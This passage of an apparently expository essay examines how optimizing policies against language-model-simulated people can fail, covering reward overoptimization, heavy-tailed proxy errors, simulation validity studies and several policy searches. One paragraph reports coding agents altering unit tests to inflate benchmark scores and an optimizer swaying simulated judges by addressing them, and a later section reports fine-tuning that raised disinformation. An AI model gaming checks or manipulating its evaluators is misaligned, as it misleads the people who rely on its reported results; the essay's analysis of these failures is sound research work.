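True welfare peaks near 40 candidates and drops below zero at around 350. At the peak, one more candidate would add about 0.007 to true welfare if it is ordinary, but it has a 0.002 chance of being an exploit, which would lower true welfare by about 3.5. The expected loss is therefore also about 0.007. Beyond the peak, the expected loss exceeds the gain, so true welfare falls.

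If exploits were ten times rarer, true welfare would peak at about 1.80, near 280 candidates. Rarer exploits allow more search and a better result, but true welfare still falls eventually. The exploit rate depends on what the optimizer tends to propose and what the simulator overlooks, so shared lineage could move the peak by changing that rate.

The smooth average combines two very different outcomes. At 100 candidates, about 82% of searches find an ordinary rule, with an average true welfare of 1.77, and the other 18% find an exploit and end at −2. Ordinary validation would probably miss the exploits. A random sample of 200 proposed rules has a 67% chance of containing none, and exploits lower the correlation between simulated and true welfare across all rules only from 0.71 to 0.66.

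### Errors with heavy tails

Errors of every size can have the same effect as a separate group of exploits if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average true value back to where it was before any search. This happens because, with such heavy-tailed errors, a very high score is far more likely to come from an ordinary rule with an enormous error than from an excellent rule with an ordinary error.

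Average true value therefore returns to its starting point. If the error is independent of true value, its tail falls off faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper bound, then average true value rises without limit.

Exponentially distributed errors lie on the boundary between these cases and can make true value level off. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives an example in which true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error averages 0.1, average true value rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the search narrows to the top tenth of scores. It then stays at 0.9 because higher scores beyond that point reflect only larger errors.

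These results on heavy, light and exponential tails all assume that the size of the error has nothing to do with how good the rule is. Without that assumption, thin tails are no protection. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for values below −1 or above 1 but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to everything in between. The error averages zero at every level of true value. Yet average true value is about 0.74 among the top 37% of scores and only about 0.31 among the top 3%, because lucky middling candidates crowd out the excellent ones. Under still stronger selection it climbs again, but only towards 1. (The paper gives this limit as 0. It is 1 because, among the middling candidates, the better ones are likelier to reach a very high score.)

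Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage when they also depend on true value. In an example Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed, the largest errors occur where true value is lowest, so selection drives true value to its minimum. True value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so how error and value are linked can matter as much as how heavy the tail is.

A KL penalty also fails when scores are heavy-tailed. An optimizer can raise its average score by c by producing scores of at least t about c/t of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence this requires shrinks towards zero as t grows. The optimizer could therefore stay very close to its original output distribution and still reach an arbitrarily high average score with no real improvement.

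Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and searched separately for token sequences with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one sample of random text was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a proxy's errors are linked to true quality, since independent, light-tailed errors could not produce the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. They acknowledge that the OpenAI reward models in Gao and colleagues' study may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

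The city's simulated residents give scores from 0 to 100, so the city's scores cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. This limits the size of errors but doesn't prevent exploits, since a bad rule that scores 98 can still beat every good one. A simulator that adds up incomes has no upper limit on its scores. Capping them would limit the largest errors but could also hide real differences, such as that between a large loss and a ruinous one.

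### How little a correlation guarantees

A city might check its simulator by measuring how well simulated and true welfare correlate across ordinary rules. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on the true improvement that such a correlation r guarantees:

true improvement ≥ r·s − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − s²)

Here s is the average proxy score after the search, in standard deviations above the starting average. The improvement is in standard deviations of true welfare. The quantity χ² measures how far the output distribution has moved. If the city picks at random from the top fraction q of rules, χ² is 1/q − 1.

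Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.9, which would be excellent for a social simulation. Choosing from the top 20% guarantees an improvement of at least 0.64, and choosing from the top 5% guarantees at least 0.18. For the top 1%, the lower bound is −1.78, which allows for a loss. If welfare and error were jointly Gaussian, the same correlation would produce an improvement of 2.40 at the top 1%. The city could not tell from the correlation alone which result to expect.

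### What the simulator leaves out

True welfare can also start to fall without any random error, when the simulator ignores something that matters and the optimizer can sacrifice it for a higher score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a set of valuable features that compete for limited resources, with a proxy that measures only some of them. If the search settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources still supporting those features could be moved to raise the score.

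Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small example that fits the city well. Let x be the size of the payment and y the ease of claiming it, with true welfare x + y. The budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. The simulated residents respond only to x. Suppose the city starts at x = 2 and y = 2, where true welfare is 4. If the search first uses the spare budget for payments, x rises to 4, y stays at 2, and true welfare rises to 6. Larger payments then require cuts to the staff who help people claim. The search ends at y = 0 and x of about 4.25, where true welfare has fallen to about 4.25.

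The city still ends up slightly better off than it began. If it had started at x = 3 and y = 3, the same search would have lowered true welfare from 6 to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which maximizing a proxy drives true value below any chosen level, but only if the neglected features can fall far enough. Neth objects that the example above meets their main condition even though the floor on y can prevent a net loss. He adds that their condition excludes any measure of value that has a minimum, even though maximizing a proxy can also cause harm as judged by such a measure.

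Neth proposes two other conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, the best achievable outcome has at least one neglected feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses that outcome, but the result may still be better than today's. Under *Actual Balance*, some neglected feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

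Actual Balance is plausible for a city that already runs a benefit. If claiming became so hard that almost nobody succeeded, no increase in the advertised payment could make up for it. The city can weaken the effect by setting floors before the search starts, for instance by banning rules that demand paperwork more than once a year. But it can do this only for features it knows the simulator neglects. Neth's results also concern where the search ends, so they do not show how many candidates it takes to get there.

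Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an optimizer that knows exactly how the world will respond to its actions and maximizes a fixed score for outcomes. They prove that the score must contain a minimum amount of information about what people value, or the result will be worse than that of a policy chosen without any knowledge:

information needed ≥ (1/a) × D

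Here a is the highest probability with which a capable optimizer could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. D is a KL divergence that compares the level of value required for safety with the level reached by optimizing an arbitrary goal. If a is one in a million, safety requires a value of 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, and optimizing an arbitrary goal gives about 0.01, then the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger amounts because they treat an outcome as an entire history of events, which could take terabytes to describe.

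Their proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, doesn't help predict the value of others. It also assumes far more knowledge than the city's optimizer has, since the city's model only proposes rules from a restricted menu. Their finding about weaker optimizers is closer to the city's problem. They show that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some limited search strength do better than no search, provided that policies that look equally good beforehand sometimes differ in practice. This result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, establishes that such a proxy exists, but the city would still have to find out whether its simulator is one and when to stop searching.

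### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which help to sort these cases.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong for the city | Typical effect on true welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Lucky errors lift some rules above better ones | Keeps rising, but by less than the score |
| Extremal | The search reaches unusual rules on which the simulator no longer tracks welfare | Can rise and then fall |
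| Causal | The simulator rewards something that accompanies welfare but does not produce it | Rises less than the score, or not at all |
| Adversarial | The optimizer manipulates the simulator | Can fall suddenly |

The Gaussian model is regressional. The exploit model and the neglected features are mainly extremal. Gao and colleagues think extremal failure caused most of the decline in their gold reward. Heavy-tailed errors are harder to classify, because they involve random noise, as in the regressional case, but can still make true welfare rise and then fall.

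*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the causal mechanism as a case in which changing the proxy may fail to change the goal. Suppose cities with long benefit-office hours have healthier residents only because those cities are richer. A simulator that learned this pattern would give longer hours a higher score, and the search would extend them without making anyone healthier. Gao and colleagues expect such failures to look much like regressional ones in their data, with gold reward rising more slowly than the proxy score.

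Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a proxy, which theirs could not do. More recent coding agents have altered unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark results, according to 2026 reports cited by Marklund and colleagues. A policy optimizer that can only submit benefit rules has no access to the simulator's code, but it could still word a rule's description to sway the simulated residents, for example by addressing them directly. A formula fitted to weaker models would not predict when this starts. The city can reduce the risk by converting every proposal to a fixed list of numbers before the simulated residents see it.

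### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes policy-gradient training, the family of reinforcement-learning methods that includes PPO, and divides errors in a proxy reward into harmful, harmless and helpful ones. An error on an output that scores below the initial average is usually harmless, because training moves away from that output anyway. The error is harmful if the output is actually among the best, because training then loses a good output. The same holds for best-of-n, which discards low-scoring outputs whatever their exact scores.

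Their second kind of harmless error is a wrong reward for a sufficiently improbable output. They prove that such errors hardly affect training, but the probability that counts as sufficiently small shrinks exponentially as training continues. With rewards between −1 and 1, output features of length one, one unit of training time, and an allowed change of 1% in the output distribution, their bound requires exploits to have a combined probability below about one in two million. After two units of training time, the limit is about one in 50 billion. An exploit rate of one in 500 is far above both limits, so the result does not contradict the exploit model. The result also gives no protection under best-of-n, which selects a high-scoring exploit whenever it draws one.

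Errors in the simulated score can help because policy-gradient training increases an output's probability in proportion to both its current probability and how far its score exceeds the current average. Suppose the city's optimizer often proposes a decent flat payment and only rarely proposes an excellent tapered one. Training can settle on the flat payment and take a very long time to leave it. If the simulated residents underrate the flat payment, training moves to the tapered one sooner, and true welfare rises faster than it would with a perfect score.

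This advantage depends on how the optimizer learns. In best-of-n, scoring errors can't improve on perfect scoring, which already selects the truly best of the n candidates. The proofs by Shang and colleagues also cover only a simplified model with a single prompt and exact calculations of each training step. To test the idea on real language models, they developed accuracy measures that give more weight to the errors expected to do harm. These measures usually predicted a model's performance after training better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. The city therefore has reason to concentrate its checks on the rules that a search is likely to select, since a simulator can be wrong about thousands of discarded rules without affecting anyone.

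## Where simulated people misjudge policies

If a simulator misjudges every rule by the same amount, the city can still use it to find the best one. When the error differs from rule to rule, a search can pick a worse rule. Suppose two simulators score the same three benefit rules (all numbers are invented).

| Rule | True welfare | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 55 | 70 | 57 |
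| Tapered payment | 60 | 75 | 61 |
| Large payment, monthly paperwork | 48 | 63 | 68 |

Simulator A overrates every rule by 15 points, so it still correctly ranks the tapered payment first. Simulator B is nearly right about two rules but overrates the third by 20 points, which leads the city to adopt the worst rule even though B's average error is only about half of A's.

An error that all candidates share cancels when the search compares their scores. It can still do harm if the city compares the winner's score with a figure measured another way. If residents' measured well-being under today's rule is 62, simulator A's winning score of 75 looks like a large improvement, even though the new rule would leave people slightly worse off.

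A language model simulating students can rank test questions correctly by difficulty but still misjudge how hard they are overall. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews studies in which language models took tests in place of students. GPT-3.5 ranked questions by difficulty in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.83. But on a Brazilian national test with 1,031 questions, ten models systematically underestimated how hard the questions were.

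### High agreement, poor choices

People often validate an automated judge with a single correlation between its scores and some reference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this correlation can be a poor guide to how well a search using the judge will perform. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores that came with the data. But choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt captured only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. GPT-5 found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random guess.

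The explanation is that each score has two parts:

score = average for the prompt + deviation of this answer from that average

Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so only each score's deviation from its prompt's average matters. But differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The correlation between GPT-5's deviations and the reference deviations was only 0.27. These figures imply that about an eighth of the overall correlation came from differences between answers to the same prompt.

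A city could make the same mistake with a simulator. Suppose it compares simulated and real approval for past proposals on libraries, parking charges and benefits, and differences between the three topics account for 80% of the variance in both. A simulator that gets each topic's average right but orders the proposals within a topic at random would have a correlation of 0.80 with real approval, yet be useless for choosing between benefit rules. The city should instead calculate the correlation among benefit rules that cost about the same, and the share of the possible gain that the city would get by following the simulator's choices.

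Tied scores made GPT-5's choices worse. The model used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about two-thirds of the time. On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 which answer was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible gain it captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier. The improvement was also less consistent when GPT-5 had to choose among four answers. Still, a city whose simulated residents give most rules a 70 or an 80 could try having them compare rules in pairs.

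Choosing among more candidates is harder still. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate at picking out a verified run when it appeared with several flawed runs than when it appeared with only one. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a judge that is right in 90% of independent comparisons would rank the best candidate above all five rivals only 59% of the time.

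The optimizer's curse also affects searches that use data from real people. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) used a large trial of text-message reminders for flu vaccination. Picking the message that seemed to work best for each patient was predicted to raise vaccinations by 20% but produced no statistically significant improvement. A method that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates found a 4% rise.

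### Simulated people are too cooperative

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. Each person or simulator played a customer who wanted, for example, to change a flight or return an order, and dealt with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time, so its apparent ability depended partly on which model played the customer.

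The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving complete information early and rarely pushing back when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Simulated users also rated the agent more generously. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

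This experiment doesn't show whether the kindness would change which agent wins. If simulated customers helped every agent equally, the error would cancel out. With benefit rules, the error is unlikely to cancel out. Suppose real residents have a 95% chance of completing each required form on time, simulated residents have a 99% chance, and anyone who misses a form loses the benefit. With one form a year, 95% of real residents and 99% of simulated ones keep the benefit. With twelve forms a year, 54% of real residents and 89% of simulated ones do. The same small error in behaviour therefore overstates the share who keep the benefit by 4 points under the first rule and 35 points under the second, which biases the search towards the rule that demands more of people.

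Better models did not reliably solve the problem. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of resemblance to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. When Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt that described how real customers behave, some behaviour became more realistic, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, so the difference may be larger or smaller for people claiming a benefit they need.

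### What digital twins get wrong

A *digital twin* is a model that imitates a particular person based on their earlier answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared twins with people in 19 preregistered studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share news articles. The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20. With other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it was no higher than about 0.23.

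The correlation of 0.20 measures how well the twins reproduce differences between people on a given question, but the search depends on how well they reproduce differences between rules. If the simulated bus driver scores every rule 10 points too high and the simulated nurse scores every rule 10 points too low, the correlation can be low even though the ranking of rules doesn't change.

The errors in the twins' group averages are more worrying. They differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people. Adding more twins would not remove this error. Some of the errors depended on the kind of policy. Twins supported regulating fees and surcharges more than people did, and were more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare. They also tended to have perfect factual knowledge. A policy search that relied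 on twins could therefore favour regulation that people like less than their twins do, or a complicated benefit schedule that only a very well-informed claimant would understand.

Simulations predict people's opinions better when they have richer information about each person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which has since been updated with newer models, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and also gave them surveys. Simulations that used only demographic details matched 60.4% of people's answers to a large social survey, hardly better than always giving the most common answer. Simulations that used the interviews and surveys matched 72.8%. When asked again two weeks later, people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The added information also roughly halved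 several distortions, including errors in group averages and exaggerated experimental effects.

Adding the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in economic games played for real money. Average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games. The effects of a benefit rule depend partly on what people do, such as filing a claim or taking an extra shift, so simulating opinions better may not much reduce the city's errors about behaviour.

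### Why a single answer is a poor test

In the study by Park and colleagues, about a fifth of people's own answers changed within two weeks. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, argue that a simulator should reproduce such variation. A recorded answer is one draw from the range of answers a person might reasonably give on different days, so checking whether a simulator matches it is the wrong test.

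Suppose every resident has a 60% chance of approving the flat payment rule and an 80% chance of approving the tapered one. A perfect simulator would reproduce those chances. A cruder simulator always gives the more likely answer, so it predicts 100% approval for both rules. Standard accuracy measures only how often a simulator's most probable answer matches the recorded one, so both simulators score about 60% on the first rule and 80% on the second. But the crude simulator can't rank the two rules, and it would predict no approval for a third rule that each resident has a 45% chance of approving.

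On a single question, a worse simulator can even score higher on accuracy. If one resident disapproves of the flat payment, a simulator that always predicts disapproval gets this right and the perfect simulator gets it wrong. Such reversals average out over many residents, but the failure to distinguish 60% approval from 80% remains, and it is the larger problem for a policy search.

Training a simulator to reproduce single answers tends to make it cruder. Wang and colleagues trained a model on answers to the same question pooled from similar people. They tested it against 193 people who had assigned probabilities to the possible answers to each of 100 questions. The KL divergence between human and simulated answers was 77.6% lower than with ordinary training. However, the probabilities were people's own estimates of how they would answer, not a record of repeated choices.

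Asking one model the same question many times doesn't produce the missing variety. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model gave nearly the same answer each time, even at a setting researchers often use to get human-like variation. A city that cares most about its poorest residents could miss the few who react badly to a rule, even if the simulated average is correct.

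### Predicting what an intervention changes

Experiments offer a more relevant test of a policy simulator. A *treatment effect* is the difference between how people respond with an intervention and without it, so an error that affects both conditions equally cancels out. Experiments also provide some of the best evidence in favour of simulation. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

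Memorization does not seem to explain this success. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, but low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Hu and Lu predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, with more difficulty on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual responses from 210 experiments, and their best model's predictions for entirely new studies were 36% better aligned with human responses.

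These results show that simulated people's responses contain information about the effects of interventions. However, a correlation pooled over 70 experiments may be high partly because some topics produce larger effects than others, which is the problem Landesberg found with prompts. A city needs to know how well a simulator ranks different solutions to the same problem.

Simulations can also find effects where there are none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which Cui and colleagues reran 156 experiments with language models. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Suppose 10 of the city's 100 proposed rules help residents and the other 90 do nothing.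 At those upper rates, a simulator would report effects for about 8 of the useful rules and 75 of the useless ones, so a rule with a reported effect would be no more likely to help than one picked at random. The sizes of the simulated effects might still separate some useful rules from useless ones, though Hullman and colleagues note that models tend to exaggerate effect sizes.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether models that give realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate-related interventions or none, and had three small language models simulate every participant. On a 100-point scale, the language models' errors on individual answers averaged about 25 points, compared with 23 for simple statistical models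 fitted to the human data. But their errors in estimating the interventions' effects were about 9 points, twice as large as those of the statistical models. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10.

Li and Ji then chose prompts as a practitioner might, by how closely the simulated answers matched those of people who had received no intervention. The prompt that matched best gave each model examples of answers from similar people, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For one model, the error in the effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the models reason from a theory of environmental values, improved the estimates in 8 of 9 combinations, but choosing prompts by realism did not reliably select it. Choosing this way was in effect a small search that optimised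 a proxy for accuracy, and it usually selected a worse simulator.

Behaviour was again harder to predict than opinion. Environmental action correlated only weakly with belief in climate change among real participants (0.11), but more strongly in the answers simulated by GPT-4o-mini (0.39). Reversing a message's argument generally moved simulated beliefs in the expected direction but changed simulated action erratically. The study used small, older models and only climate experiments, so newer simulators may do better. Its warning about choosing a simulator by realism still applies until someone tests how well the newer ones predict effects.

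### Rules unlike those used for validation

A city can check its simulator only against rules that people have already lived under or answered questions about, but a policy search isn't limited to rules like those. Suppose requiring f forms a year lowers true welfare by f²/4 points, and every past rule required one or two forms, for losses of 0.25 and 1 point. A simulator that assumes a straight line through those two values fits the past data perfectly. For monthly forms, it predicts a loss of 8.5 points, when the real loss is 36. If requiring forms more often saves money that can fund larger payments, the search will tend to favour the rules where the simulator's error is largest.

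People often keep whatever option is preselected, which psychologists call a default effect. In the digital-twin studies, the twins showed a strong default effect in a classic, published experiment but not in a new design. Peng and colleagues think the models had probably learned the published result from their training text. Validating a simulator on famous experiments could therefore overstate how well it would perform on a newly invented rule.

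A simulator can also match past behaviour while getting the reasons for it wrong. *What People Almost Did* (2026) points out that behavioural tests cannot distinguish between people who act identically for different reasons. For example, two residents may both fail to claim a benefit, one because she has never heard of it and the other because he can't cope with the forms. A simulator that models every missed claim as the result of ignorance could match past claims exactly, but it would overestimate how well a rule that pairs a big advertising campaign with more paperwork would work.

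GPT-4 also predicted the results of unpublished experiments well. This is good evidence against simple memorization, and it suggests that predictions can succeed in unfamiliar cases. But researchers designed those experiments for ordinary purposes, whereas a policy search selects rules with unusually high simulated scores. Hullman and colleagues argue that a simulator that succeeds in one setting may still make systematic errors in another.

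Many defenders of simulation would still test its results on real people. Hullman and colleagues describe using simulations to decide which designs to test on people, and Li and Ji recommend a similar screening role. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many systems with simulated users, then checking the ranking on a smaller set of tasks with real users. The city could pilot the five rules with the highest simulated scores. But if all five rely on monthly paperwork, the pilot will reveal the problem without including a better rule. Adding a few winners from much weaker searches would give the city other options.

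## What happened when policies were optimized against simulated people

At least four research groups have run complete policy searches against people simulated by language models, and a fifth used such simulations to train models that write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. None of the five tested the results on real people. Two older projects did, but they ran their searches with simpler artificial players.

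### Tax rates

In *LLM Economist*, the tax simulation described earlier, Karten and colleagues searched over the tax rates in the seven US federal income brackets. The planner sets the rates, 100 simulated workers adjust their hours for 128 steps, and the planner can then move each rate by up to 20 percentage points. A standard run of 3,000 steps allows about 23 revisions. That is few candidates, but each revision draws on earlier results, so the search is probably stronger than 23 random draws.

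The planner's final schedule raised simulated welfare 93% above its level under the 2024 US rates. Karten and colleagues also tested a schedule based on economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for the best tax rates, which depends on how strongly incomes respond to taxation. The abstract reports an improvement over Saez, but in the detailed results the Saez schedule raised welfare more, by 114%. That schedule was hardly an independent benchmark, because the researchers found it by trying variations on the planner's schedule in the same simulator and keeping the best one. This in effect extended the search, which raised simulated welfare further.

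The 93% is hard to interpret. A worker's utility in this test depends on income, hours and a yes-or-no judgment of whether the worker is satisfied with the taxes. A "no" carries a penalty large enough to cut utility roughly in half, so changing every "no" to "yes" could nearly double simulated welfare without changing anyone's income or hours. For one worker whose utility the researchers plotted, the later tax schedules removed almost all of the penalty. The same Llama model wrote the schedules, played the workers and made the judgments. One simulated entrepreneur was satisfied because he kept 68% of his next dollar, above a target of 65%. A planner could learn to set rates that just meet such targets, whether or not real entrepreneurs have them.

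The welfare formula has a weakness that a stronger search could exploit. It divides each worker's utility by that worker's current income, which gives poorer workers more weight. Suppose utility were the square root of income. A worker with an income of 100 would have a utility of 10 and add 0.10 to the total. If high taxes discouraged work and income fell to 25, utility would fall to 5, but the worker would add 0.20. The planner could therefore raise the score by making everyone poorer. It does not seem to have done so, since the distribution of pre-tax income stayed stable during the run. Fixing the weights before the search would remove the problem.

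Some of the gains in simulated welfare cannot be clearly attributed to stronger search. Simulated welfare rose from 62% of its estimated maximum when tax years lasted 8 steps to 90% when they lasted 128, but the number of revisions varied between about 23 and 47 with no clear trend. Karten and colleagues attribute the improvement to workers having more time to adjust. Using GPT-4o instead of Llama raised the figure to 98%, but the researchers did not report changing the planner and the workers separately, so the improvement could come from a more capable planner or from workers who responded differently.

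Karten and colleagues also let the simulated workers elect their planner. With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other and left the third about 25% worse off. With a hundred workers, the planner changed almost every year, and simulated welfare rose or fell with the quality of the winner's policy. Even inside the simulator, then, workers' approval was an unreliable guide to their welfare.

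### Housing queues

*SRAP-Agent* (Ji, Li et al., 2024) searched for rules to allocate public housing. A rule sets who can join which queue, who goes first, how many chances each applicant has to choose, and which homes each queue offers. GPT-3.5 played the applicants. Full simulations are slow, so the researchers trained a predictor on past simulation results and ran a genetic algorithm against its predictions. The search could therefore exploit errors in those predictions as well as inaccuracies in how the simulation represented people.

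The policy score rose by about 20% over 50 iterations, starting from a pool that included randomly generated policies. The advantage was much smaller over three allocation rules taken from real societies and run in the same simulator. The policy optimized for satisfaction had a social welfare score of 427.6, compared with 420.1 for the best of the three. This difference of 7.5 is within the ±12.7 margin reported for the optimized policy's score.

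Ji and colleagues involved people only to compare the rationality of individual answers from humans and language models. Nobody measured whether real applicants would fare better under the chosen rule. The genetic algorithm is not a language model, so it could not inherit GPT-3.5's misconceptions about housing applicants, but it could still find, by trial and error, policies that scored better because of them.

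### What the scores left out

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* searched for combinations of measures against harms from AI in the news media. For political manipulation, it considered 31 possible measures, which give more than two billion combinations (2³¹). To score a combination, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote three short stories about the harm as if the measures were law, then rated how severe and widespread the harm was in each new story. A genetic algorithm kept 201 combinations in each generation and stopped when it no longer found improvements. A run took a couple of days and cost between $60 and $180.

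The full objective also included each measure's cost and how much the public wanted it. When the researchers left cost out, 67% of the runs selected at least one measure that their own panel considered legally or technically unworkable, such as making it illegal to use AI to misrepresent the facts. Nine of the 31 measures against political manipulation were unworkable, so a random set of seven would include at least one of them 94% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the search favoured unworkable measures, only that the score did not penalise them. Excluding all nine from the start leaves 2²² combinations, or about 4.2 million.

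An algorithm that was not a language model chose the measures, but o3-mini both wrote the stories imagining each law's effects and judged those effects. The researchers argue that if o3-mini favoured its own writing, all the improvements would be inflated and the ranking would stay the same, but this is true only if the inflation is equal for every combination of measures. As a check, they compared its ratings with those of two Claude models, which gave lower scores but found improvements that were not significantly different in size. This gives some reassurance about the ratings but not about the stories. If o3-mini wrongly imagines that labelling AI-generated articles stops manipulation, any other model that reads its story will also rate the harm as lower.

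People had also rated some of the stories, and o3-mini's severity ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79. The ratings concern how harmful a story seems, and the researchers say they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction. Different runs often ended with different combinations that scored about equally well, but the real effects of those combinations could still differ a great deal.

The results of *PolicySim* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) show a side effect outside the objective. The study optimized rules for a social media platform, such as which posts to recommend to which users. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, simulated the users after training on real Twitter data. The optimizer was a contextual bandit, a method that learns which actions earn a high reward in which situations while continuing to experiment. It used its own small neural networks rather than the model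 that simulated the users, although it did read numerical summaries of the users' profiles and memories.

One objective was to get users with opposing views on abortion law to interact without becoming hostile. The share of interactions between opposing sides rose from 4% to 56%, and measured toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. A simpler bandit method reached 50%, but toxicity rose to 0.063. Another objective was to limit the spread of a false claim, and the optimized rule reduced the share of misinformation from 40% to 24%.

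The first of these rules also coincided with a large shift in the average user's opinion, from 0.01 without the rule to 0.38 with it, on a scale from −1 (against anti-abortion legislation) to 1 (in favour). The reward depended on disagreement between users, their engagement and toxicity, but not on which way opinion moved. A real platform that shifted its users' views on abortion this much in either direction would face serious objections. More contact between opposing sides may not be a benefit either. Christopher Bail and colleagues, whose work Huang and colleagues cite, reported in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization.

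### Winning over a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured harm directly while optimizing for simulated approval. They trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for candidates and social media posts about news events. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people.

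For each product, candidate or event, a model wrote two messages. Every audience member commented on both and chose one. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model then trained on the message the majority chose. A second method, *text feedback*, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou trained each model for one pass through 1,024 cases in each field and tested it on 1,024 new ones.

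GPT-4o checked messages from before and after training for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is the share of contests the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% means no gain. The harm columns give the percentage of messages with each problem.

| Harm | Qwen win rate | Qwen harm, before → after | Llama win rate | Llama harm, before → after |
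|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 50.5% | 0.9 → 1.3 | 55.9% | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 53.0% | 5.7 → 7.2 | 54.9% | 5.1 → 6.4 |
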